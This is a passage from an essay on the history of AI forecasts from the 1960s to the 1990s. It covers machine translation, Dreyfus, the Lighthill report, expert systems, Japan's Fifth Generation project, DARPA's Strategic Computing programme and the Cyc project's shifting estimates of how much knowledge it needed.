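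In 1962 Good made an early attempt to identify where most of the work lay. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them were spent on the human form. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which could not play draughts at all. A much more expensive version would then match a baby, and a slightly more expensive one would match a baby Newton, which people could educate and ask to design its successor. This argument assumes that the time evolution took reflects how hard the engineering will be. By that measure, the specifically human part is well under a tenth of one per cent of the work, and the draughts programs of the day represented almost no progress on the rest.

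Engineers have since built machines that converse fluently without first building an artificial lizard, so his order of steps was not necessary. He also thought that much the same design would become far more intelligent if somebody paid for a larger version, which was closer to what happened with neural networks.

### Shannon, Pierce and the Air Force

In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported a more modest estimate from a US Air Force study group, which had concluded that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance until 1980. Simon had set the same deadline for a much larger achievement. Licklider reasoned that engineers might need five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers, which would leave fifteen years to use it. He added that the fifteen might be ten or 500, but his plan was worth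 following in any case.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth proposers, gave reasons for caution at a panel in 1961. He said a computer can imitate any machine that people can fully describe, but nobody could describe the brain that way. Computers worked through one small operation at a time, and a single wrong connection usually caused errors. The brain seemed to do many things at once and kept working when parts failed. Shannon suspected that efficient pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single component had a simple job. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent.

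This is a fair description of a modern neural network, except that engineers run the networks as programs on digital machines. Shannon was also right about timing. In 1963 he called the simulation of nerve cells an important line of research with a long-range future, but he expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Funding for neural networks almost stopped after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what the simplest kind could not do. Shannon thought machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He gave no year, so his cautious prediction was harder to prove wrong than Good's optimistic one.

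At the same panel Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that with more memory the 704 could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. Minsky set no date by which he would lose, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

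Other people did predict when a reading machine would arrive. In August 1957 the translation researcher Erwin Reifler promised that a device able to read a whole page at a glance would exist within about two years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who collected failed predictions of this kind, reported in 1959 that the best estimates he knew put a reliable and versatile print reader five years away. In 1963 none was yet in sight. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that read ordinary books aloud, so even the five-year estimate that the skeptical Bar-Hillel thought reasonable was about twelve years too early.

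### Machine translation from 1954 to 1966

Machine translation was the first field to go from demonstration to disappointment. On 7 January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had chosen the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that in five years, or perhaps three, computers might well be translating in important functional areas of several languages.

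Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation research in roughly ten years. Progress was quick at first because a computer can easily store a dictionary and replace words or phrases one after another. Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field, later explained that this progress had misled people because the many problems researchers had solved were the simplest, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

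Bar-Hillel's best-known example is a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for a small child. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, which dictionaries and grammars don't tell them. A programmer could add a special rule for boxes in pens, but the next sentence would need another rule. Bar-Hillel also rejected giving the computer a universal encyclopedia, since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. He claimed that no existing or imaginable program could settle the meaning of "pen" here.

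Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his day but wrong to extend his claim to all imaginable ones, since current language models translate the sentence correctly. They learned the relevant associations from text, without being given a list of the sizes of household objects. He had allowed for this possibility, writing that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn in a sophisticated sense.

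In 1966 a government advisory committee known as ALPAC reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. Pierce, the skeptic of the 1961 panel, chaired the committee. It also found recent output less readable than the sentences of 1954, since the later programs had to translate text that nobody had selected for them. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser cites, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

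Dostert's promise had some merit for narrow uses. In 1977, about twenty years after his deadline, a Canadian program began translating weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and a fixed style. Good translations of general text came only in the 2010s, with neural networks.

### The first-step fallacy

The Georgetown demonstration and the program behind it were real, but people drew mistaken conclusions from them. In a 1963 anthology, the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. In 1982, *Fortune* magazine called this error the "first-step fallacy".

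1. A program can do a simple version of the task, such as translating sixty chosen sentences.
2. The full task is more of the same, with more words, more rules and longer sentences.
3. The method will keep working as the task grows, and the cost will grow roughly in proportion.
4. The simple version is therefore a known share of the whole, and the time it took shows how long the rest will take.

The first premise was true, but the second and third were not. If they had been, a system with 250 words would have been half a per cent of the way to a vocabulary of 50,000, and the remaining work could have been divided among more programmers. The sentence about the box uses only common words, yet a system with all 50,000 would still have got it wrong. It needed something the first system did not have at all, so the percentage was meaningless.

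According to a review of Dreyfus in The New York Review of Books, the principle he rejected was the second premise, that going from simple to complex means going from less to more. Supporters of AI could state this premise more carefully. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) describes a continuum of intelligent behaviour, leaves how far machines can go along it to research, and doesn't claim that machines with human abilities will exist soon. A continuum alone doesn't justify the fourth step, because the later stretches may be much harder than the early ones.

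The inference isn't always wrong. In the late 1980s neural networks learned to read handwritten digits, and this proved to be a real first step, because engineers later used the same basic method to train much larger networks to recognise thousands of kinds of object. A critic can't dismiss a success just because it is small. Someone has to test the second and third premises by trying the method on larger cases that weren't chosen to suit it and recording how fast the errors and the cost grow. ALPAC's comparison was a test of this kind.

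### The abilities Dreyfus found missing

Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess Newell and Simon's AI work. Dreyfus found that early success in game playing, problem solving and translation had been followed by unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he examined, had been difficult from the start. He was especially critical of the publicity. One reviewer had praised Herbert Gelernter's geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The program compared the triangle with its mirror image, found that all the sides matched, and concluded that the angles did too. Pappus had published this proof around the year 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be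 proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They were not doing so in 1963. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

Dreyfus explained the difficulties by listing abilities that people have and programs lacked. He called the first *fringe consciousness*, a vague awareness of things outside the focus of attention. For example, a chess player whom Simon had recorded began his analysis by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended. Good players examine fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, and that something about the whole board had drawn his attention to it. He distinguished this "zeroing in" from the "counting out" of moves and replies that follows, which a computer could do.

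*Essence/accident discrimination* means seeing what matters in a problem. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver (GPS) with the remarks of a person thinking aloud about the same logic exercise. At one point the person realised that applying a rule again would undo its first application, and went back to correct the earlier step. GPS did nothing comparable. A later version could plan by ignoring unimportant details, but only because the programmers had already sorted its twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that needed insight.

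*Ambiguity tolerance* lets people narrow down a meaning only as far as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean pressed up against me when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. *Perspicuous grouping* combines the other abilities and lets people recognise a face or an artistic style without a checklist of features. Dreyfus contrasted this with patients with brain injuries who had to count the sides of a triangle before they could identify it.

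Dreyfus concluded that programmers could not write these abilities into a digital computer. Further progress in the areas that depended on them would need an entirely different kind of computer, and the only prototype was the brain. In the meantime, according to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* (2018), he advised researchers to work on a symbiosis of people and computers, much as Licklider had.

Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously. Papert answered in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. This is a sound objection to the word "never", but it doesn't show that the existing methods would succeed. Papert also called Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess a muddle. In 1967, two years after Dreyfus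 had written that no program could play even amateur chess, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat him at the game.

Dreyfus was right that the programs of 1965 lacked these abilities, and that more heuristics of the same kind would not supply them. He also saw, two years before the deadline, that Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions were in trouble. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time, and much of his argument holds up well when read that way.

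Parts of Dreyfus's argument have not held up. Deep Blue won mainly by counting out, so zeroing in was not necessary for chess. DeepMind later gave AlphaGo something similar to zeroing in, a neural network that picks out promising moves before the search begins, and it ran on digital hardware. Dreyfus's worst mistake was probably to argue that learning could not solve the problem of language because a learner would need the missing abilities to begin with. Language models start with no grasp of context and acquire a good deal of it from text. Neural networks are still programs on digital machines, and he had said that no such program would do, so a defender cannot easily claim that they are the different sort of computer he was waiting for.

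### Combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

The third premise of the first-step fallacy, that computing work grows in proportion to the size of the problem, fails badly when a program has to search. If a theorem prover can apply any of ten rules at each step, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 1,000 of three, and every extra step multiplies the number by ten. This is called combinatorial explosion. The table shows how long a computer would need to try every sequence at a million a second. The last column assumes a good heuristic that leaves only three rules worth trying at each step.

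| Length of proof | Ten choices per step | Three choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.8 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 steps | 3.2 million years | 58 minutes |
| 40 steps | about 3 × 10²⁶ years | 385,000 years |

With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster lets the program find proofs only three steps longer in the same time. The heuristic helps much more, but it only postpones the combinatorial explosion. Percentages can also mislead, because a program that can find any ten-step proof has covered half the length of a twenty-step proof but only one ten-billionth of the search.

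In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to survey the field. One of the four chapters in his survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), is titled "Past Disappointments". The council published the survey in 1973 with comments by four other scientists, including the AI researcher Donald Michie (the *Lighthill Report* page outlines the volume). Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He thought that the work in between, which he called building robots, was worthwhile only if it contributed to one of these. He blamed much of the disappointment on combinatorial explosion. Researchers had hoped that a general program could solve difficult problems by reasoning from basic facts about the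 world, but there were too many possibilities for it to work through.

John McCarthy, by then head of the AI laboratory at Stanford, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery, when researchers had known about it from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. This is true, and Minsky had made the point about chess in 1961. But people can know about an obstacle for years without finding a way past it. McCarthy conceded that some researchers had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics, and that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published mistaken predictions based on them.

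McCarthy's stronger argument was that Lighthill had left out AI's main subject, the study of how problem-solving works, whether by a person or a machine. Lighthill had cited automatic landing as a task in which ordinary engineering did better than AI. McCarthy agreed that it did, given radio signals and a straight, clear runway. But he argued that to land on a dirt strip with potholes and cows, a machine would have to see and understand what was there, which no ordinary method could do. He also complained that too many AI papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he judged the field only moderately successful so far.

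Lighthill and McCarthy were both wrong about chess. Lighthill complained that programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy said he would lose a £250 bet if they were no better by 1978. In 1968 the chess master David Levy had bet him that no program would beat Levy in a match within ten years, and Levy won. McCarthy also thought master-level play probably had to wait until programs could use general patterns of position, but in 1983 a machine called Belle reached master strength mostly through very fast search on special hardware. Deep Blue's later success confirmed that the combinatorial explosion did not prevent strong computer chess.

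According to histories cited by Muehlhauser, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, considers the doubts about AI badly timed, because the field was very productive and researchers kept removing items from the list of things AI supposedly could not do. One of her examples is Dendral, a Stanford program that used chemists' knowledge to interpret mass spectrometer data. Her account is compatible with the disappointments of the period, since researchers were closing items on the list while learning that human-level AI was further away than they had thought.

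### How the estimates lengthened

The first known survey of experts shows that opinion had moved away from the boldest dates by 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near the field, who were asked when computing systems would show adult human-level intelligence.

| Answer in 1972 | Share of respondents | Period |
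|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The middle respondent expected human-level machines between 1992 and 2022, which was too early by nearly every definition in use. The largest group, which answered "more than 50 years", has not been wrong so far, but that answer is easy to defend because it has no upper limit. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Even so, the survey is useful evidence against the idea that the whole profession expected human-level AI within a few years.

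Others asked easier questions. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, considered machines "still remote" from the complexity of human thought. They described hypothetical products to AI experts and asked when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. Such forecasts are easier to score than one about intelligence in general. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

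McCarthy gave up on a single date. By 1972 he was using a range of five to 500 years, arguing that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. In 1977 he told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He added that the Einsteins had to come first and that it would take five to 500 years. In 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots.

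McCarthy meant the decimals as a joke, but he was serious in claiming that most of the remaining work was insight, and that a large engineering project would be wasted until somebody had it. This claim is as hard to test as other counts of breakthroughs, because he did not name the missing ideas. His range of dates is nearly impossible to refute before 2477. It was of little use to anyone planning a budget, but it reflected how uncertain the timing was, which Good's range of 1984 to 2004 had understated.

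McCarthy kept to this view for the rest of his career. In the talk transcribed as *John McCarthy*, he observed that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the logic of simple statements, which George Boole invented 150 years later. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said that human-level AI needed new ideas and that nobody can know when someone will have one. The interviewer, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, asked how many areas of common sense people would have to work out before they made progress on common sense in general. McCarthy guessed twenty, but added that someone who looked at even ten finished ones might realise that there were only three.

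## National programmes and the attempt to write down common sense, 1980 to 1995

McCarthy thought that AI lacked ideas, but by 1980 many of his colleagues had decided that it mainly lacked knowledge, which programmers could supply by asking people what they knew and writing it down. Companies and governments spent heavily on this approach, which also led to Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense. Cyc's founders said how many entries they needed, how much labour these would take and when they would finish, so later readers can check their progress against these figures.

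### Knowledge as the missing ingredient

Much of the evidence came from Dendral, the Stanford program for chemists. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to build it, later set out the argument with Douglas Lenat in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987). The paper describes a typical problem, finding the structure of a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. The limits of three-dimensional space alone allow 42,867,912 structures. The number of bonds that each kind of atom can form reduces these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum then leave 1,284,792, and basic chemistry leaves 1,074,648. When the programmers added rules for interpreting a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, one structure remained.

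Dendral had avoided the combinatorial explosion because it contained a lot of chemical knowledge, and its search method hardly mattered. Lenat and Feigenbaum generalised this into the Knowledge Principle, that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of specific knowledge about that task. They also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that researchers did not need to discover any sophisticated new method of reasoning to produce intelligent behaviour. This implied that no breakthroughs in method remained, though they still expected a great deal of laborious work.

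### Two rules and a rusty car

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's rules to a case. A very small one for doctors might have two rules:

1. If the patient's temperature is above 38 °C, then the patient has a fever.
2. If the patient has a fever and reddish spots, then the patient has measles.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a child has measles. The program finds rule 2, which has this conclusion, and checks its conditions. It has no information about a fever, so it uses rule 1 and prompts the doctor for the child's temperature. The doctor types 39, which establishes the fever. The program then prompts for whether the child has spots, and if the doctor types "yes", it reports measles. Working systems had hundreds or thousands of rules, often with numbers showing how certain each conclusion was.

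Suppose somebody enters a rusty car. The engine is at 90 °C and the bodywork has reddish spots, so the program reports measles. (Lenat and Feigenbaum use a similar example.) Both rules are reasonable for patients, but nobody has told the program that only living things catch diseases, because a specialist would never think to mention it. The programmer can add a condition that the patient must be a person, but a feverish child in clown make-up would then require another. Researchers called this weakness brittleness, because the programs did well inside their subject and failed abruptly outside it.

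*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives a less obvious example. A medical system might have a rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has x. This looks sensible to people because they know about doctors, interviews and symptoms. The program has only the symbols, and its rule might as well begin "If the result of F083(A,B,C) was D". Nothing in the rule would make the program treat an answer about, say, illegal drugs as less reliable.

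### Narrow optimism and the 1984 warning

Expert systems were useful despite their brittleness. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many practical tasks. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook history on the results. R1, a program that configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

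Most of the period's optimism concerned narrow products of this kind, and the boom did not bring another wave of failed forecasts of human-level AI. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of something like human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum were an exception to the focus on narrow products, as their dates for Cyc show.

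Several senior researchers thought even the narrow optimism had gone too far. *Fortune* reported in 1984 that Minsky and Roger Schank, who worked on language understanding, considered the new systems largely twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. That year Drew McDermott opened a panel of AI researchers by describing a "deep unease" among those who had been in the field for more than about four years. He feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster, and he called on his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter".

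McDermott also described a worst case for the next five years. The American government's driverless vehicles would not move, Japan's national programme and the start-up companies would fail, and funding for anything connected with AI would disappear. He meant this as a warning, but much of it happened. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s, many of the start-ups failed, and the American defence research agency cut its AI budget. The vehicles did move, though slowly, and the Japanese programme ran for its full ten years.

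### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and opened ICOT, a research institute for it, the following year. The four earlier generations of computers had differed in their electronics, but the fifth was meant to differ from them by storing knowledge and drawing conclusions from it.

The planners wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, when existing computers made well under a million. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. The planners also wanted automatic translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, leaving people to correct the rest. Ordinary users would be able to talk to the computers and show them pictures.

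The government spent about 54 billion yen on the project, or roughly $400 million. ICOT reached the lower end of its speed target with machines that divided the reasoning among hundreds of processors, and it wrote an operating system and a programming language for them. But it produced no machine that could hold a conversation or translate to the planned standard, and it had gradually moved away from those goals. Few outsiders wanted the special hardware, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. When the main project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

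ICOT met its main technical target but missed its larger purpose. The planners had treated fast deduction as the foundation for everything else, but a program with too little knowledge gains very little from speed. At 100 million inferences a second, the two-rule system would still have diagnosed the rusty car with measles. Supporters could fairly say that the project trained many Japanese researchers in parallel computing, but this benefit was much smaller than what the planners had promised.

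The announcement had a large effect abroad. Britain's Alvey report led the government to restore funding it had cut after Lighthill's survey. American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

### Strategic Computing

The American defence research agency, DARPA, announced its own programme, Strategic Computing, in October 1983. The planners worked backwards from three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots that took spoken commands, and a program to help naval commanders manage a battle. These applications needed better vision, speech recognition and expert systems, which in turn needed faster computers. DARPA gave the parts separate schedules and expected them to fit together later. It asked for about $600 million for the first five years and, according to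 the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, spent about $1 billion over ten.

The vehicle met its early milestones. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road near Denver at 3 km/h, and by 1987 it could reach about 20 km/h on a clear road. However, its vision system relied on the road looking different from its surroundings, and shadows or mud could cause errors. DARPA ended the project without a vehicle that the army could use. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a desert course of more than 200 km in a DARPA race, so the goal was achievable, but about fifteen years later than the planners had hoped.

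The other results were mixed. DARPA-funded researchers built a speech recogniser, Sphinx, that handled about 1,000 words from speakers it had not been trained on. The navy used a planning program at its Pacific Fleet headquarters, while the pilot's assistant got no further than simulators. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme had significant technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence. The roadmap's weakest point was assuming that separate parts would combine into a general ability if each arrived on time.

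### The plan for Cyc

In 1968, Minsky estimated that about 100,000 "elements of knowledge" would let a machine behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He told unconvinced readers to multiply both figures by ten, so his estimates ranged from 100,000 to 10 million. He did not say exactly what counted as one element.

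Lenat started Cyc at MCC in 1984, after working on programs that learned by discovery. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) describes how he used one of them, Eurisko, to design a fleet of imaginary ships that won a war-game tournament in 1981. But Eurisko tended to stop producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge to learn much more, because people learn by relating new things to what they already know. He decided that programmers would have to supply the first large stock of knowledge by hand.

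Lenat and his colleagues based the plan on a one-volume encyclopedia. They mainly wanted the knowledge that its writers had taken for granted. For example, one article says that coke is a hard, grey, porous fuel left after coal is heated without air, and that people use it to extract metal from ore. It doesn't say that a process usually consumes its fuel, that half a piece of coke is still coke, or that nobody would use the process unless the metal were worth more than the coke and the ore.

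In the first phase, the researchers would work through about 400 articles, one of each type, and enter both the stated facts and the unstated ones. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would add the other articles by copying the most similar entry and changing the details. Someone entering Britannia metal, for instance, would start from pewter. Lenat and colleagues calculated the labour from the number of articles, most of which were only a paragraph long. If one person could enter a paragraph a day and worked about 200 days a year, then:

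30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 paragraphs a year = 150 person-years

They expected to finish in about a decade.

After the first phase, the team would have entered about 1% of the articles but, by its own estimate, half of the common sense. That estimate assumed that related articles require much of the same common sense, so a person who had entered everything needed for "Lions" should find almost nothing missing when she came to "Panthers".

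The team proposed a way to test this assumption. In the autumn of 1985, an average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. If the assumption was right, the number would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles. If it didn't fall, nobody could say how large the total number of entries was. Few roadmaps include such a clear description of what evidence would count against their own estimates.

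### One assertion and one inference

Cyc stored its early knowledge in frames. A frame is a record for one concept, with labelled slots for its properties and for its links to other concepts. Part of the frame for communicating looked like this:

```
Communicating
  actors: (communicator a) (recipient b) (message c)
  constraints: (CanUnderstand b a c)
```

The second slot contains an assertion. When *a* sends *b* the message *c*, *b* has to be able to understand it.

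With this assertion, Cyc could find an exception to the rule about medical interviews. The specialist who entered the rule had to connect its terms to concepts already in Cyc, so he would mark an interview question as a kind of querying. Cyc could then work out how such a question might fail.

1. It looked for a list of failures under the interview question and found none.
2. It followed the links upwards, from the interview question to querying, then to two-way communication and finally to communicating.
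3. There it found the constraint, and it substituted the doctor for *a*, the patient for *b* and the question for *c*.
4. Another frame defined the ways an action fails as the negations of its constraints, so Cyc concluded that the rule was unsafe if the following was true:

```
(NOT (CanUnderstand patient dr query))
```

In English, the first exception was that the patient did not understand the question. The same procedure produced five more, including that the patient didn't want to give the true answer or remembered it wrongly. The specialist had not entered any of them. This improved on the isolated rules of an expert system, although the researchers had chosen the example and supplied the general knowledge it needed.

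Cyc's developers later moved from frames to a language closer to predicate logic, a standard notation for statements about things and their relations. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat explains that a mechanical procedure can draw the same conclusions from such statements as a person would, and that the other problem is doing so quickly enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum had pointed out in 1987 that pairing a million entries allows a trillion one-step inferences. They mentioned this as a strength, but it also brings back the combinatorial explosion that knowledge was supposed to prevent.

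### A total that kept moving

By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that just under a million frames would cover what people generally know. They cited three estimates of about this size:

- Cyc's own plan implied 30,000 articles with about 30 frames each, or 900,000.
- A Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary expected 200,000 words, with a frame for each word in each of a few languages.
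- Minsky suggested that a person stores four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over about 200,000 hours, this comes to 800,000.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each estimate multiplies a known quantity by a guess. Nobody had shown that a word needs one frame, or that people store four things an hour rather than forty. The paper acknowledged that other methods, such as counting the connections in the brain, gave much larger numbers. It proposed to settle the matter by building the collection and seeing how big it became.

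Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that this would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They thought that 20% to 50% of the million might be enough, assuming useful knowledge is spread evenly through the whole. Cyc would then learn faster by reading than from hand-coding. This second phase would take roughly another decade and produce "a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". Finally, Cyc would do its own research. They ranked their claims by confidence, and had only "suggestive evidence" that the whole programme might be possible before 2000. They published a longer version of the paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991.

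Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, reported that Cyc had grown to about half a million entries and needed "tens of millions" of facts, rules of thumb, stories and other items. He expected the collection to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994, to about 50 million. At roughly that point, he thought, it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994.

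Half a million entries were half of the total stated in 1987, and the authors had considered that many enough to get started, but they were only 1% of the amount Lenat expected in 1994. Some of the difference between the two estimates may come from the units, because one frame can hold many facts and Lenat did not say exactly what he was counting. He reported that the basic concepts were converging and that each new fact took less work to enter, which supported part of the 1985 plan. But reducing the work per entry does not limit how many entries common sense requires.

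The table tracks the count to the 2020s. The figure for 2016 comes from WIRED, and the figure for 2025 comes from *Cyc*, an essay that Liu calls an obituary for the project.

| Year | Stated requirement | Entered by then | Expected or actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 100,000 to 1 million elements, or ten times as many | Project not yet begun | Good sense at the lower figure, great intelligence at the higher |
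| 1985 | 30,000 articles and the common sense behind them | Early work; 10,000 frames planned for the first phase | Encyclopedia finished in about a decade |
| 1987 | Under 1 million frames, of which 20% to 50% might do | No count given | Learning by reading after about a decade |
| 1989 | Tens of millions of items | About 500,000 entries | Learning mostly on its own from the end of 1994 |
| 1995 | About 1 million axioms to begin learning | About 1 million axioms | People still entered the knowledge by hand |
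| 2016 | No new total | 15 million rules | Specialised commercial uses |
| 2025 | No new total | 30 million rules | No evidence of general intelligence, according to Liu |

Liu puts the cost at $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The project took four times the money and ten times the labour estimated in 1987, and it produced about thirty times as many entries, if a rule is comparable to a frame. The predicted switch to learning by reading never came, even though the project had long passed the size at which the team first expected it, so stopping too early is an unlikely explanation.

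Lenat (1995) wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started the work "knowing we had little chance of success" but saw no alternative. The earlier papers partly support this. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum said they were betting their professional lives on their hypotheses and found it scary. But the 1989 article described the switch as on schedule and gave no sign that its author thought the odds were poor.

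### Smith's critique and Cyc's defenders

*Artificial Intelligence* published the 1991 paper with a long critique by Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, Smith objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from very broad principles to engineering details, skipping the theory in between about what it is for a system to represent something or mean something by a symbol. He argued that a representation's meaning depends on its context and on how somebody uses it, that explicit statements capture only part of what people know, and that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it describes.

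Whether a sentence is true can depend on the purpose it is used for. If a little milk has spilled on the fridge shelf, "There is no milk in the fridge" is true for someone who wants a cup of tea but false for someone checking whether the fridge is clean. A programmer could enter a rule for each purpose, but people have new purposes all the time. If Smith was right, no number of entries would be enough for Cyc, which is a worse problem than not knowing how many it needed.

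Lenat and Feigenbaum had treated difficulties like these as practical ones. When something was awkward to represent, the team added a new kind of slot. Lenat argued in 1989 that Cyc only had to handle the 99% of cases that come up in daily life. It described time with about 50 relations, such as one event ending during another, and he accepted that it failed on exotic sets of moments that most people couldn't reason about either. The whole collection didn't have to be consistent. Cyc could keep contradictory beliefs apart, just as physicists had worked for decades with both a wave model and a particle model of light. The developers later divided Cyc into contexts called microtheories, so that Dracula could be a vampire in one and vampires could be imaginary in another.

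Microtheories answer part of Smith's objection, but somebody still has to decide which context applies, and this choice is often the hard part of understanding a sentence. GPS had much the same weakness when people supplied its table of differences.

Other defenders object to judging Cyc by the number of its entries. A column in Cognitive World contrasts Google's 70 billion things with Cyc's 15 million, which are mostly general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". One rule like this replaces a huge number of separate facts about bicycles and their wheels, which is a good reason not to compare the two totals. But if entries differ so much in value, the number entered is also a poor measure of Cyc's progress, and Lenat's own forecasts relied on that number.

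Cyc's strongest practical defence is that it can show its reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would ask for patients suitable for a clinical study and get a chain of logical steps explaining each choice. In 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus argued that such reasoning could help make language models more trustworthy. These are good uses for a large collection of rules, but they are a long way from a machine that learns by reading. Liu adds that Cycorp, the company that took over the project, made matters worse by being secretive and insular. Outsiders therefore had little chance to test the system, and its supporters had little independent evidence to offer.

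Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that machines needed a great deal of everyday knowledge, but language models later passed many tests of common sense without the hand-coding that the two men thought unavoidable in the 1980s. The elegant solutions they dismissed in 1987 included the wish "If only our neural net were big enough", yet much of the later progress came from making neural networks bigger.

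Smith's record is also mixed. He was right to doubt that people could write common sense down as a list of explicit statements. But language models handle context far better than Cyc did, and most do so without taking any part in the world.

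## Hardware estimates, lists of criteria and an AGI roadmap, 1988 to 2012

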